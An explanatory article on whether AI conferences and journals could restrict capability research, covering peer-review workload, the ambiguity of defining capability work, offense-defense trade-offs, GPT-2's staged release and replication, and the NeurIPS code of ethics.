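# Restricting AI capability research through conference and journal norms, and the problem of enforcement

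## What are AI research venues, and what would it mean to restrict capability research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) conferences and journals select papers mainly on scientific merit. Some researchers have asked whether they should also consider what a paper lets other people do. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) described a field with strong habits of openness, growing worry about misuse, and no agreement on how to balance the two.

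The proposals would restrict capability research, meaning work whose main result is that AI systems can do more, or can do the same at lower cost. A venue, meaning a conference or journal, could refuse such papers or bar authors who ignore the rule. It could also hold such papers for a safety review, a proposed process that would assess the danger of publishing a paper and could block or limit publication. Any of these measures would help enforce a publication norm, a shared expectation about what researchers should publish, when and in how much detail. NeurIPS, the field's best-known conference, has no general rule of this kind, and its reviewers score papers partly on their expected impact on AI.

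### Why the field publishes at conferences

In many sciences, researchers present unfinished work at conferences and save the finished paper for a journal. In machine learning, the branch of AI that builds systems by training them on data, researchers publish the finished paper at a conference. Reviewers vet it at full length, and hiring committees count it as a publication. The usual explanation is that conferences decide faster than journals. A conference has a fixed date, so its organisers must answer every author by a deadline. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS took full papers until May 6 and set September 24 for decisions, about twenty weeks later. Journals take papers all year and have no common deadline. Of the sixteen articles from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) that NeurIPS (2026) lists for presentation this December, nine carry submission numbers from 2023 or 2024.

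Three general conferences dominate the field. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) began in Denver in 1987, according to FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026*, and meets this December in Sydney, with satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held its 43rd meeting in Seoul in July. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is the youngest of the three. Researchers often send work on language to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and work on images to the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). The main journals are the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) and the newer *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which sets its reviewing deadlines paper by paper. Journal authors also want the conference audience, and NeurIPS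 is including 64 TMLR papers in this year's programme alongside the JMLR ones.

Outsiders use conference acceptance to judge researchers. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China track the world's elite AI researchers by who publishes at NeurIPS, as the Hindustan Times reported in *The two-horse AI talent race*.

### One paper's path

Suppose a university group has a new way of training language models and wants to publish it at NeurIPS 2026. The group will often first post a preprint, a public copy that no reviewer has vetted, usually on the repository arXiv. Volunteer moderators at arXiv screen papers for basic suitability but do not review them in depth. The Insider (2026) reported that arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month since October 1, after receiving a record 40,363 manuscripts in September. The limit was a response to the volume of submissions, not to any danger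 posed by the research.

Posting a preprint does not hurt the group's chances of acceptance. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) allows preprints and tells reviewers not to look for them. The result may therefore have been public for weeks before anyone at the conference reads the paper.

The submission is anonymous and has at most nine pages of main text, plus a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and societal impact. Organisers can desk-reject it, which means turning it down without judging its merit, for faults such as revealing the authors' names. NeurIPS (2026) announced in its June newsletter that the chairs of a separate track, for papers that argue a position, had decided this year to desk-reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for breaking a rule that people must substantially write the text themselves. The chairs could use detection software, but no comparable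 detector exists for dangerous capability work. The episode is therefore better evidence that organisers are willing to enforce a rule on content than that every such rule can be enforced.

The remaining papers go to reviewers, who are researchers and often authors at the same conference. Each reviewer writes an assessment, rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. A 6 requires groundbreaking impact on at least one area of AI and exceptionally strong reproducibility. A capability restriction would conflict with these criteria because it would penalize papers for having a large effect and for giving enough detail for others to repeat the work.

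An area chair manages the reviewers for each paper and drafts a summary judgement, the meta-review. This year the authors then had from July 27 to August 3 to respond. After further discussion, the area chair recommends acceptance or rejection, and a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs, checks that they are applying similar standards. The program chairs, the researchers who run that year's conference, make the final decision and do not simply average the scores. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs described rejecting some highly rated papers after area chairs raised serious problems that reviewers had missed.

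A reviewer or area chair who suspects that a paper breaches the NeurIPS code of ethics can flag it, and additional reviewers then comment on it. These ethics reviewers cannot reject papers, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. A future restriction on capability research could use this existing process.

If NeurIPS accepts the paper, it publishes the paper with its reviews, and at least one author must register and present it in person. If not, the authors have two weeks to decide whether to make the rejected version public on OpenReview, the website conferences use to manage peer review.

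### The size of the job

NeurIPS received 9,467 main-track submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Submissions to ICLR have grown faster, from roughly 490 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026). The table compares the latest full counts, with ICML's taken from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) and ICLR's from *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

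| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | 5,290 | 20,518 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 18,054 |
| ICML 2026 (all tracks) | 24,661 | 6,552 | 17,886 |

The available figure for NeurIPS 2026 is a count of reviews, about 92,000 according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). At ICLR 2026's ratio of 3.9 reviews per submission, that would mean roughly 23,000 or 24,000 papers, though this is an extrapolation, not an official count. The next increase looks larger. ICLR 2027 is on course to exceed 60,000 submissions, according to the same paper, even though ICLR now caps each author at 20 and limits authors who have never published at a major venue.

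These numbers matter because somebody has to apply any restriction. If a proper review takes two hours, reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours of expert time. Spending ten more minutes per review to consider danger would add about 15,000. Specialists are much scarcer than ordinary reviewers. ICML 2026 had 56 ethics reviewers, or one for every 440 submissions, and four program chairs. Peer review is also not very consistent at its existing job of selecting papers. NeurIPS organisers twice tested the consistency of their own decisions, and the results implied that an independent second committee would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

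### What counts as capability research

The definition given above sounds usable until one applies it to actual papers.

A training method that achieves the same result with fewer resources is the clear case of capability research. *Fed-SB*, by Singhal and colleagues, is one of the TMLR papers at NeurIPS this year and presents such a method. It applies to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, when several parties hold the data and do not want to pool it, and it reduces how much they must send one another. The paper, whose full title includes the word "private", is also work on keeping data confidential, which many people would want a venue to encourage.

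A benchmark is a set of test problems with a scoring rule. Publishing one does not itself make any system more capable, and its main result is a measurement, so it falls outside the definition of capability research. But developers work towards what they can measure. If software can mark the answers automatically, a developer can also train a model on similar problems and reward it for each correct solution. A benchmark of hard programming tasks can therefore both show the public how advanced AI has become and help developers improve the next model.

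Safety techniques are the most awkward case because they can also advance capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the original model to score well with it. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method to get systems to pursue goals that nobody can write down as a formula, but it also did much to make language models useful products. Reward models are now also used in capability research. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* by Lee and colleagues, another TMLR paper on the NeurIPS list, is about applying them to get better answers by using more computation on each question.

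The definition could be changed to judge papers by their purpose, but authors could then rewrite their introductions to pass. Judging papers by their eventual effect would require reviewers to make forecasts, often about work that other people have yet to do. The "main result" test in the definition avoids both problems but lets through reward models, most benchmarks and probably a good deal of theory. For example, *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon*, also on the TMLR list, analyses the mathematics of an algorithm used to train neural networks. Its main result is about understanding, but engineers may well train better models because of it.

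The test is also too broad. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) highlights a method for outlining tumours in medical scans that beats earlier ones. The method lets AI systems do more, but hardly anyone worried about advanced AI has this kind of work in mind. Whittlestone and Ovadya attributed the difficulty to the nature of AI research, much of which develops very general capabilities with many different uses. A workable rule would probably need a constantly revised list of covered topics, with exceptions, and current practice provides no such list. NeurIPS asks authors to label their contribution, but the labels are categories like "theory" or "negative results", and the organisers expect most papers to go under "general".

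### Preventing misuse and slowing progress

People who want restrictions may be after either of two things, and the difference decides what the rule should look like.

One aim of restricting research is to keep a specific result from people who would use it to do harm. Research meant to be beneficial whose results could also cause serious harm is called dual-use research. In February 2019, OpenAI gave this concern as its reason for not immediately releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2. A rule with this aim would apply to a small number of papers, each posing a specific threat, and a venue would have options other than rejecting them. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide release decisions into content (what is released), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). A venue could publish a finding without its code, or delay publication until the makers of a vulnerable system have fixed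 the fault and secrecy is no longer needed.

The other aim is to slow AI progress in general, so that safety research or government has time to catch up. The danger here comes from the accumulation of papers, even if no single paper is harmful. *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the policy literature, lists temporary and permanent pauses on AI development among the field's proposals, and a publication rule with this aim would be a weaker version of these. It would have to cover a large share of ordinary, well-meant work. Withholding code would achieve less here, because the idea is often what speeds others up. Delaying publication, which is a compromise under the first aim, would be the whole purpose of the rule.

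Preventing misuse and slowing progress can require opposite rankings of the same papers. *Fed-SB* would be of little use to a criminal, but a rule for slowing progress would cover it. CVPR 2026 also accepted a paper on membership inference attacks against image generators, which reveal whether a particular picture was in a model's training data. That technique could violate someone's privacy but adds nothing to what the generators can do, so a rule against misuse might restrict the paper while a rule for slowing progress would allow it. A venue that used one rule for both aims would get many of these cases wrong.

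### Restricting papers and restricting research

A venue controls its own programme, but not what people study or post online. NeurIPS declined more than 16,000 main-track papers in 2025, but rejection does not keep a paper's contents secret. To withhold the research, the authors would also have to keep it off preprint servers and company websites, which is a far stronger demand than an ordinary rejection.

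Restricting research means acting before there is a result to publish. Whittlestone and Ovadya point to the boards that must approve biomedical and behavioural studies on human subjects before they begin, and suggest that assessing risk at that stage might threaten openness less than suppressing finished work. Employers, funders and governments are better placed than conferences to do this. Venues still influence research indirectly, because a doctoral student who knows that no good conference will accept a topic has reason to choose another. But a company could comply with a ban on publishing while continuing the research and keeping the results to itself, and Whittlestone and Ovadya count the resulting concentration of power among the risks of caution about publishing.

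A venue can enforce a restriction only by taking away what it gives people. NeurIPS's current rules allow it to reject a paper, exclude someone from its reviewing system, pass names to other conferences and to employers, and impose sanctions at future meetings. Those penalties are serious for a student who needs publications to get a job, but much less so for a researcher at a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable models. That researcher already has the job, and the lab can publish on its own site or not at all. The people most constrained by a rule are therefore unlikely to be those whose work most affects the frontier. Venues also depend on their authors. In 2026 NeurIPS linked its handbook to a US sanctions tool that covered far more institutions than the law required it to exclude. Researchers reacted with alarm, and the organisers corrected the link and apologised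 on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page. That rule was easy to withdraw because it was a mistake. A deliberate restriction on capability research would put more strain on the venue's relationship with its authors, because supporters would have to keep it in place while some of the conference's most productive authors objected.

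## Would keeping capability papers out of print reduce harm?

Withholding a paper reduces harm only if the people who would misuse it lose more than the people who would defend against them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what that comparison depends on. Their framework covers deliberate misuse but leaves out the ordinary benefits of science and wider effects such as unemployment and military instability, so they offer it as one input to publication decisions. It is also much more useful for preventing misuse than for slowing AI progress. Whether withholding papers would slow progress depends more on how fast methods spread and who relies on them.

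### What attackers and defenders gain

A paper makes no difference to attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or by getting it from other attackers. Researchers often add that some other group will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because every group could use it to justify publishing. Instead, they tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This helps the case for venue rules, because a venue, unlike a single lab, decides for thousands of groups at once.

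A paper helps attackers who lack the knowledge in it only if they notice it, understand it and find enough of what they need in it. A description of a method may still leave them short of data, computing power or engineering skill. Defensive papers can also help attackers, who can practise against a published detector until it no longer catches them.

Publication therefore matters most to people who can apply a result but could not discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in the zone depends on what researchers release. An original insight helps strong teams that would not have had the idea. Code helps weaker teams, because strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, help people who could not afford to train it. A venue that published a paper without its code would mainly hinder less capable attackers.

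The same questions apply to defenders. A warning helps them little if they already knew of the danger, and in AI the defender is often a large technology company with many researchers. Such a company may be more likely than anyone else to find the result on its own, in which case small-time attackers would learn much more from publication than the company would. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a fix once they hear of the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

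Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula for combining these factors. Two careful people could go through the same list and disagree about a paper, though they would at least know which of their assumptions differed.

### Why software flaws are a poor model

Many arguments for publishing risky AI research come from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think this works because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, since finding a software flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

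AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that nobody can patch. In one case that Shevlane and Dafoe cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to give up. Telling the public to be more suspicious has a drawback, because people may start to distrust true information as well.

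The closest equivalent to a patch is software that detects AI output. In the telephone case, using it might mean monitoring private calls. Detectors also produce false alarms. OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a usable detector of machine-written text would have to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, when the available methods were right in the low to mid 90s. If a platform runs a detector that is right 95% of the time on a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, it catches 9,500 of them and also flags 49,500 posts by real people.

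Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They reason from examples and don't count cases, so "a significant fraction" is not a numerical estimate. Their argument also seems weaker for AI that attacks software, because the software can still be patched.

### A fake-news generator and a cheaper way to train

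In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a language model that writes fake news, to study the threat and develop a detector. They published the code, gave the larger versions' weights to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights openly several months later.

A state propaganda agency may well employ people who could have built Grover without help. A small spam operation probably could not build it but could run the finished model, so the weights would help it far more than the paper would. Grover can also help defenders, since the largest version identified text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. But an attacker who has the detector can discard every article it catches and publish the rest. Grover's makers found that these remaining articles were harder to detect until they retrained the detector on many of them.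 A few large platforms could adopt a detector fairly easily, but private email would be much harder to cover. This suggests that the best choice would be to publish the findings and share the weights and the detector only with researchers and platforms, at least for a while, which is close to how the makers first handled the weights.

Suppose a paper's only result is a way to train language models at half the usual cost. There would be no particular attacker, no victim to warn and no flaw to fix. Everyone who trains models would gain a little, including people who build defences, so the framework gives almost no reason to restrict the paper. Yet someone who wants to slow AI progress would object to it more than to Grover, because developers can spend the savings on larger models. For that person, the value of withholding the paper depends on whether other groups would soon find the method,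 whether the leading companies already have it, and how much the whole field would slow without it.

The two cases overlap more than this suggests. Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging a line of research rather than the current weaknesses of one paper. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 pointed out that the model was too hard to steer for disinformation, but other groups soon began to solve that problem. By the same reasoning, cheaper training could count as a misuse risk, since it lets more people build a harmful model. A venue that followed this advice very far would restrict much the same papers as one that wanted to slow progress.

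### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. But OpenAI published a technical paper the same day, along with a much smaller model. The episode is therefore a test of withholding the tools needed to use a result after the idea is public, and it cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the paper private.

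The company then released larger versions over nine months. Their size is counted in parameters, which are essentially the weights.

| 2019 | OpenAI's release | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Grover's makers present it, without releasing the large versions |
| August | 774 million | NVIDIA trains a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters; a Brown University team releases a copy of the full GPT-2 |
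| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Other groups have already released larger models |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a full-size version to the public. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling released one that same month. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they trained it using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data, but their model did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. They started from Grover's code, which its makers had published to help people defend against machine-written text, but which helped to undo OpenAI's restriction within about three months.

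Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Persuasion failed at Brown, and that one release made a full-size model available to anyone. A voluntary norm against releasing something generally works only if every group that can produce it is willing to comply.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported on OpenAI's monitoring of online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse but no sign of anyone building working tools. These people seemed to have little technical skill, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement. A venue that publicly marks a paper as dangerous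 may therefore attract the people it wants to keep away from the work.

OpenAI's monitoring could not detect misuse by governments or sophisticated criminal groups, and the company was assessing its own decision. People could also clearly misuse the model in some ways. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on material from four extremist ideologies and got it to produce consistent propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it still reported no strong evidence of misuse.

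This could mean that the delay prevented harm or that there was little harm to prevent. The Brown replica somewhat favours the second explanation, since a full-size model had by then been public for more than two months without any visible wave of abuse. But nobody ran the comparison that would settle the matter, and a few months is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

Opinion at the time was divided. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively and that many suspected a bid for publicity. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that others in the field thought the decision was a smart precaution. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers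 have to consider how people will misuse the models they release.

The most lasting result may have been a safety review that could block papers. OpenAI signed contracts with outside groups that wanted to study the unreleased model. A partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The review depended on a signed contract and on partners wanting access to the model, and each agreement took extensive negotiation.

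In February 2019, OpenAI wrote that nobody could control research of this kind without slowing down AI as a whole. It treated the slowdown as an unwanted side effect of preventing misuse, but a supporter of slower progress could take the same sentence as an argument for control.

### How fast methods spread now

The cost of replicating GPT-2 has since fallen about 600-fold. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the original training cost at about $43,000 and said he could now beat the model's score for about $73. Many of the recent improvements came from a public code repository, but published methods explain only part of the drop. On his figures, the hardware costs about a tenth as much per hour as in 2019, and newer chips also explain part of the fall in training time from a week to about three hours. Whatever the causes, a restriction that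 relies on replication being expensive will get weaker every year.

Preprints now spread ideas through the field within months, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026), a study of 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Huang used citation patterns to estimate how far each paper turned later research in a new direction. Accepted and rejected papers scored the same on average, whereas we would expect a difference if rejection kept ideas from spreading. But Huang could score only 62% of the papers, and the submissions missing from the citation data were concentrated among rejected papers that nobody had reposted to arXiv. The rejected papers that were scored are therefore mostly ones whose authors put them online anyway. The result suggests that rejection alone does little to stop ideas from spreading, but it doesn't show what would happen if authors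 also kept their work private.

There is less evidence on independent rediscovery, and it is mixed. Huang found simultaneous discoveries to be much rarer at ICLR than in physics. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 features of AI systems, each invented three to five times by different groups. One is attention, the mechanism that selects which parts of its input a model uses at each step. Spiro counted five inventions of attention, or four when counting only those with different fields of application and no shared authors.

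Neither count measures how often a second group would make a discovery if the first withheld its paper. Spiro's count may overstate independent discovery, because groups with no authors in common could still read one another's papers. Huang's figure can miss rediscoveries, because a group that sees its idea on arXiv will usually cite the preprint or drop the project. If the first group had withheld its paper, the second would have carried on. Rediscovery under a restriction would probably be more common than the ICLR record suggests, but nobody knows by how much.

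Withholding papers would probably set back developers behind the frontier the most, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to slow the most advanced systems this way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of scale, advances shared across the field, and techniques that one developer keeps to itself. In its analysis, shared and private advances contributed equally to making smaller models efficient, and algorithmic advances mattered less at the frontier than below it.

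Leading labs would also lose something if capability papers went unpublished. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the need to adapt new algorithms to existing hardware and software among the barriers to using them at scale. Large labs are best placed to do that work, so they benefit from reading other people's papers even when they publish few of their own.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a mathematical model of how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier. In the model, catching up could become much slower if leading companies keep their advances from spreading, but it continues in the long run as long as the field makes any shared progress. Withholding papers would presumably work in a similar way, so a partial restriction could delay the followers, but only a nearly complete one could stop them. A delay may be enough for someone who wants time to prepare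 defenses against a specific misuse.

### The case for holding papers back

When nobody is sure how dangerous a result is, waiting keeps a venue's options open, because it can publish a withheld paper later but cannot recall a published one. Stability AI tried something like this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the company first let people use the model through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. After that, the company could no longer take the model back. The leak illustrates why caution before release is valuable and how easily a plan to wait can fail.

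Delaying a paper prevents misuse only if somebody uses the time to build a defence. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A journal or conference could hold a paper for some months, but the longest studies would probably take longer than any delay it could impose. If no defence is possible, waiting only postpones the harm, although a long delay may still be worthwhile. Supporters of slower progress would benefit even without a specific defence, because they would still have gained six months if another group rediscovered a method after that time.

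Restriction also reduces the number of groups that can reproduce a result. OpenAI admitted in February 2019 that others could reproduce GPT-2, but expected its release strategy to limit how many would do so at first. This argument is strongest for ideas that very few people could have had. Shevlane and Dafoe consider the extreme case of knowledge that only a handful of the world's best scientists could produce. Even highly capable attackers would then depend on publication, and withholding the idea would matter more than withholding the code. The argument is weaker for a method that needs an enormous training budget, since few groups could reproduce it in any case. Whether restriction slows progress depends mainly on whether it excludes the frontier labs, which are the most likely to have an equivalent method already.

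### The case for publishing

Outsiders cannot properly check claims about research they cannot examine. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on large general-purpose AI models, recommended outside audits during staged releases and suggested a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they report something unflattering. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that openness lets the public see some of what labs are working on. Supporters of either kind of restriction need to answer this argument, especially if they want to slow progress, because governments and safety researchers cannot respond to a development they have not heard about.

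Publishing can also help defenders. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model, he accepted that there were dangers and argued that researchers needed access to guard against them. This argument is good where a defence exists and can spread, as with many software flaws, but poor for phone calls that imitate someone's voice. It has little bearing on restrictions meant to slow progress, because there is often no specific attack to defend against.

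Some researchers object on grounds of academic freedom. They think scholars should be able to choose their questions and share their answers without a committee's permission, even if openness sometimes does harm. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreements about openness are really about its consequences, but they accept that someone who treats it as a fundamental value may reject any restriction on principle. They quote the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, which says AI research should remain open and accessible to all, but also that restricting access is prudent when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. A narrow rule against misuse could meet that condition, but a rule for slowing progress mostly could not, because few of the papers it covered would pose that kind of danger.

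Openness also keeps knowledge from collecting in a few companies. According to the Stanford report, for example, when developers share multilingual models openly, other people may be able to adapt them to languages with too few texts to train a model from scratch. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established and legitimate procedures for deciding what to withhold would reduce the risk of concentrating knowledge, partly by stopping labs from using misuse as an excuse for secrecy. This risk is a weak objection to a rule that withholds a handful of dangerous papers a year, but a much more serious one to a rule meant to slow the whole field, because universities and small developers depend on shared methods, while the largest companies would still have their private ones.

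## What do venue rules already require or forbid?

NeurIPS and the ACL conferences can already reject a paper because of the harm it might do, even if the science is good. But they seldom restrict what authors may study. They mostly ask authors to think about harm and write down their conclusions, and their outright bans are few and narrow. Neither the 2026 NeurIPS handbook nor the ethics guidelines of ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared reviewing service for ACL conferences, prohibits papers merely for making AI systems more capable.

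### NeurIPS from 2020 to 2023

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) introduced two rules. Every paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences. The conference could also reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, for instance if its methods or applications had "a primary purpose of harm or injury".

In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) promised not to reject any paper solely because of its impact section, though it could still reject one because the research itself was harmful. Authors could also write that the section did not apply if their work was very theoretical, or general enough that they foresaw no particular application. That exemption covered much of the research that matters most to people who want to slow AI progress, since a better training algorithm has no particular application.

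NeurIPS ethics reviewers may have had more power in 2020 than they have had since. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) quoted the computer scientist Michael Littman as saying that reviewers and area chairs would judge only technical contributions, but that a flagged paper would also need a positive assessment from a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics. This would have given the ethics reviewers something close to a veto. However, the call for papers gave them no such power, and the next year's organisers ruled it out.

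For 2021 the program chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, wanted authors to start thinking about responsible research while writing their papers. Authors had to complete the checklist, but they could often answer "no" without risking rejection, and the chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward candour about possible harm. The new rule was weaker in other ways. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining responsibility and deliberation*, note that the conference now encouraged a discussion of societal impact instead of requiring one, and asked only about negative effects. The discussion also counted towards the page limit, which the 2020 statement had not, although the chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine.

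*NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) gave authors a public list of what counted as an ethical problem, which they had lacked in 2020. Part of the list covers effects on society, such as whether a method directly facilitates injury or could seriously damage the environment. The rest covers how researchers do their work, including whether they obtained consent for personal data and whether a dataset could reinforce bias.

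The organisers of the NeurIPS 2021 ethics reviews called them "educational, not prohibitive" in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). They assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, including those unlikely to be accepted, which makes sense for teaching authors but would waste effort if the only aim were to keep harmful work out. The program chairs did reject one main-track paper on ethical grounds, because they judged that its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. The rejection therefore did not establish that the topic was off limits.

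In 2022 NeurIPS released a first draft of a code of ethics, along with a list of datasets that researchers should no longer use. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, wanted norms that would teach authors about harm and dual use rather than penalise them for technically important research. They also reported that someone asked during the reviews whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a sound paper. The 2020 call for papers already allowed this, so the rule was evidently not well known.

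NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (2023), by committee chairs Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, described it as an initial version that sets out what the conference expects of authors, reviewers and organisers. Earlier guidelines had mainly given people questions to consider, but a paper can violate the code. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) treated the code as a minimal standard and allowed rejection for gross violations, but also said that ethics should "guide, not limit" scientific discovery.

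### What the 2026 code forbids

The code is now part of the handbook that NeurIPS gives to authors and reviewers. Its clauses differ a great deal in force.

| Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS refuses | Research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal; circulation of work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity |
| Authors must | Pay research participants properly; follow existing procedures for studies on people; respect dataset licences |
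| NeurIPS strongly discourages | Work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy, speech or liberty |
| Authors should | Consider how their technology could injure or kill people; protect against security risks; say whether it could help with fraud or impersonation; release high-risk models with safeguards |

The weapons ban is the clearest prohibition, and it depends on the main purpose of the research. It forbids a paper on making an autonomous weapon deadlier but allows one on tracking moving objects from the air if its authors mainly want to count cars, even though a weapons maker could use the same method. Dual-use research is by definition meant for benefit, so a test of primary goals will nearly always miss it. The 2020 call was somewhat broader, since it covered any research whose primary purpose was harm or injury and gave weapons only as an example.

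The clause on illegal activity, by contrast, is too broad if read literally. Research can facilitate a crime without anyone intending it to, so the clause would cover a great many papers, including most work on generating realistic speech or persuasive text. The handbook does not specify how directly a paper must help, or whose law counts. NeurIPS's 2023 guidelines acknowledged that conduct may be legal in one country and illegal in another. The word "circulation" also implies more control than a conference has. NeurIPS can refuse to present or publish a paper, but its own rules allow authors to post it on arXiv before review.

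The code's requirements on pay, studies on people and dataset licences are firm, but they govern how researchers treat people and data, and have little to do with what others can do with the finished work. A team that halves the cost of training a language model complies if it obtained its data properly. The code is less strict about consent, since authors who could not ask for consent can explain why instead. One clause on surveillance is harder to classify. It says surveillance "should not" be used to predict characteristics such as race or sexuality, which reads like a ban but is less explicit than the refusal in the weapons clause.

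### What it asks authors to consider or disclose

Most of the code's provisions on misuse are requests, and an author who follows them can still publish the method. Authors should consider how their technology could foreseeably hurt people through direct use, side effects or misuse. If an application could open security holes, they should recommend or build protections. They should also say whether an approach could help someone impersonate a public figure or influence an election.

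The request about high-risk models comes closest to restricting what researchers release. Models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as making users accept a code of conduct. NeurIPS presents this part of its ethics code as proposed reflection and actions. It sets no threshold for high risk and names nobody to test whether the safeguards work. The clause also covers the model but not the paper, so an author could comply by restricting access to the weights while explaining in the paper how to train a similar model. As with GPT-2, restricting the weights would mainly hinder people who lack the skill or money to train one themselves.

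Authors who find a security vulnerability in someone else's system should follow the owner's disclosure procedures. This is the only part of the code that delays publication, and it depends on the system having an owner who can fix the fault.

Other requests in the same list favour openness. Authors should give enough information for others to reproduce their results, and should make code, weights and training settings accessible where outsiders need them for scrutiny. Authors have some flexibility, because a description of the code can count towards reproducibility, as can the code itself. But the handbook has no rule for which request takes priority when the information needed to check a result is also what makes the result dangerous, so an author who withholds details for safety could lose marks for reproducibility.

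The paper that introduced Grover, a fake-news generator, would probably satisfy these rules today, because Grover's makers discussed the danger and at first restricted access to the larger models. Reviewers might flag the risk of deception as an ethical concern, but the code of ethics would not require NeurIPS to reject the paper.

### Who can reject a paper on ethical grounds

The 2026 review form lists eight kinds of major concern that reviewers can flag, including safety and security, deception and harassment, environmental impact, and human rights. General progress in AI is not among them. Ethics reviewers only advise, and the program chairs formally hold the power to reject a scientifically sound paper on ethical grounds.

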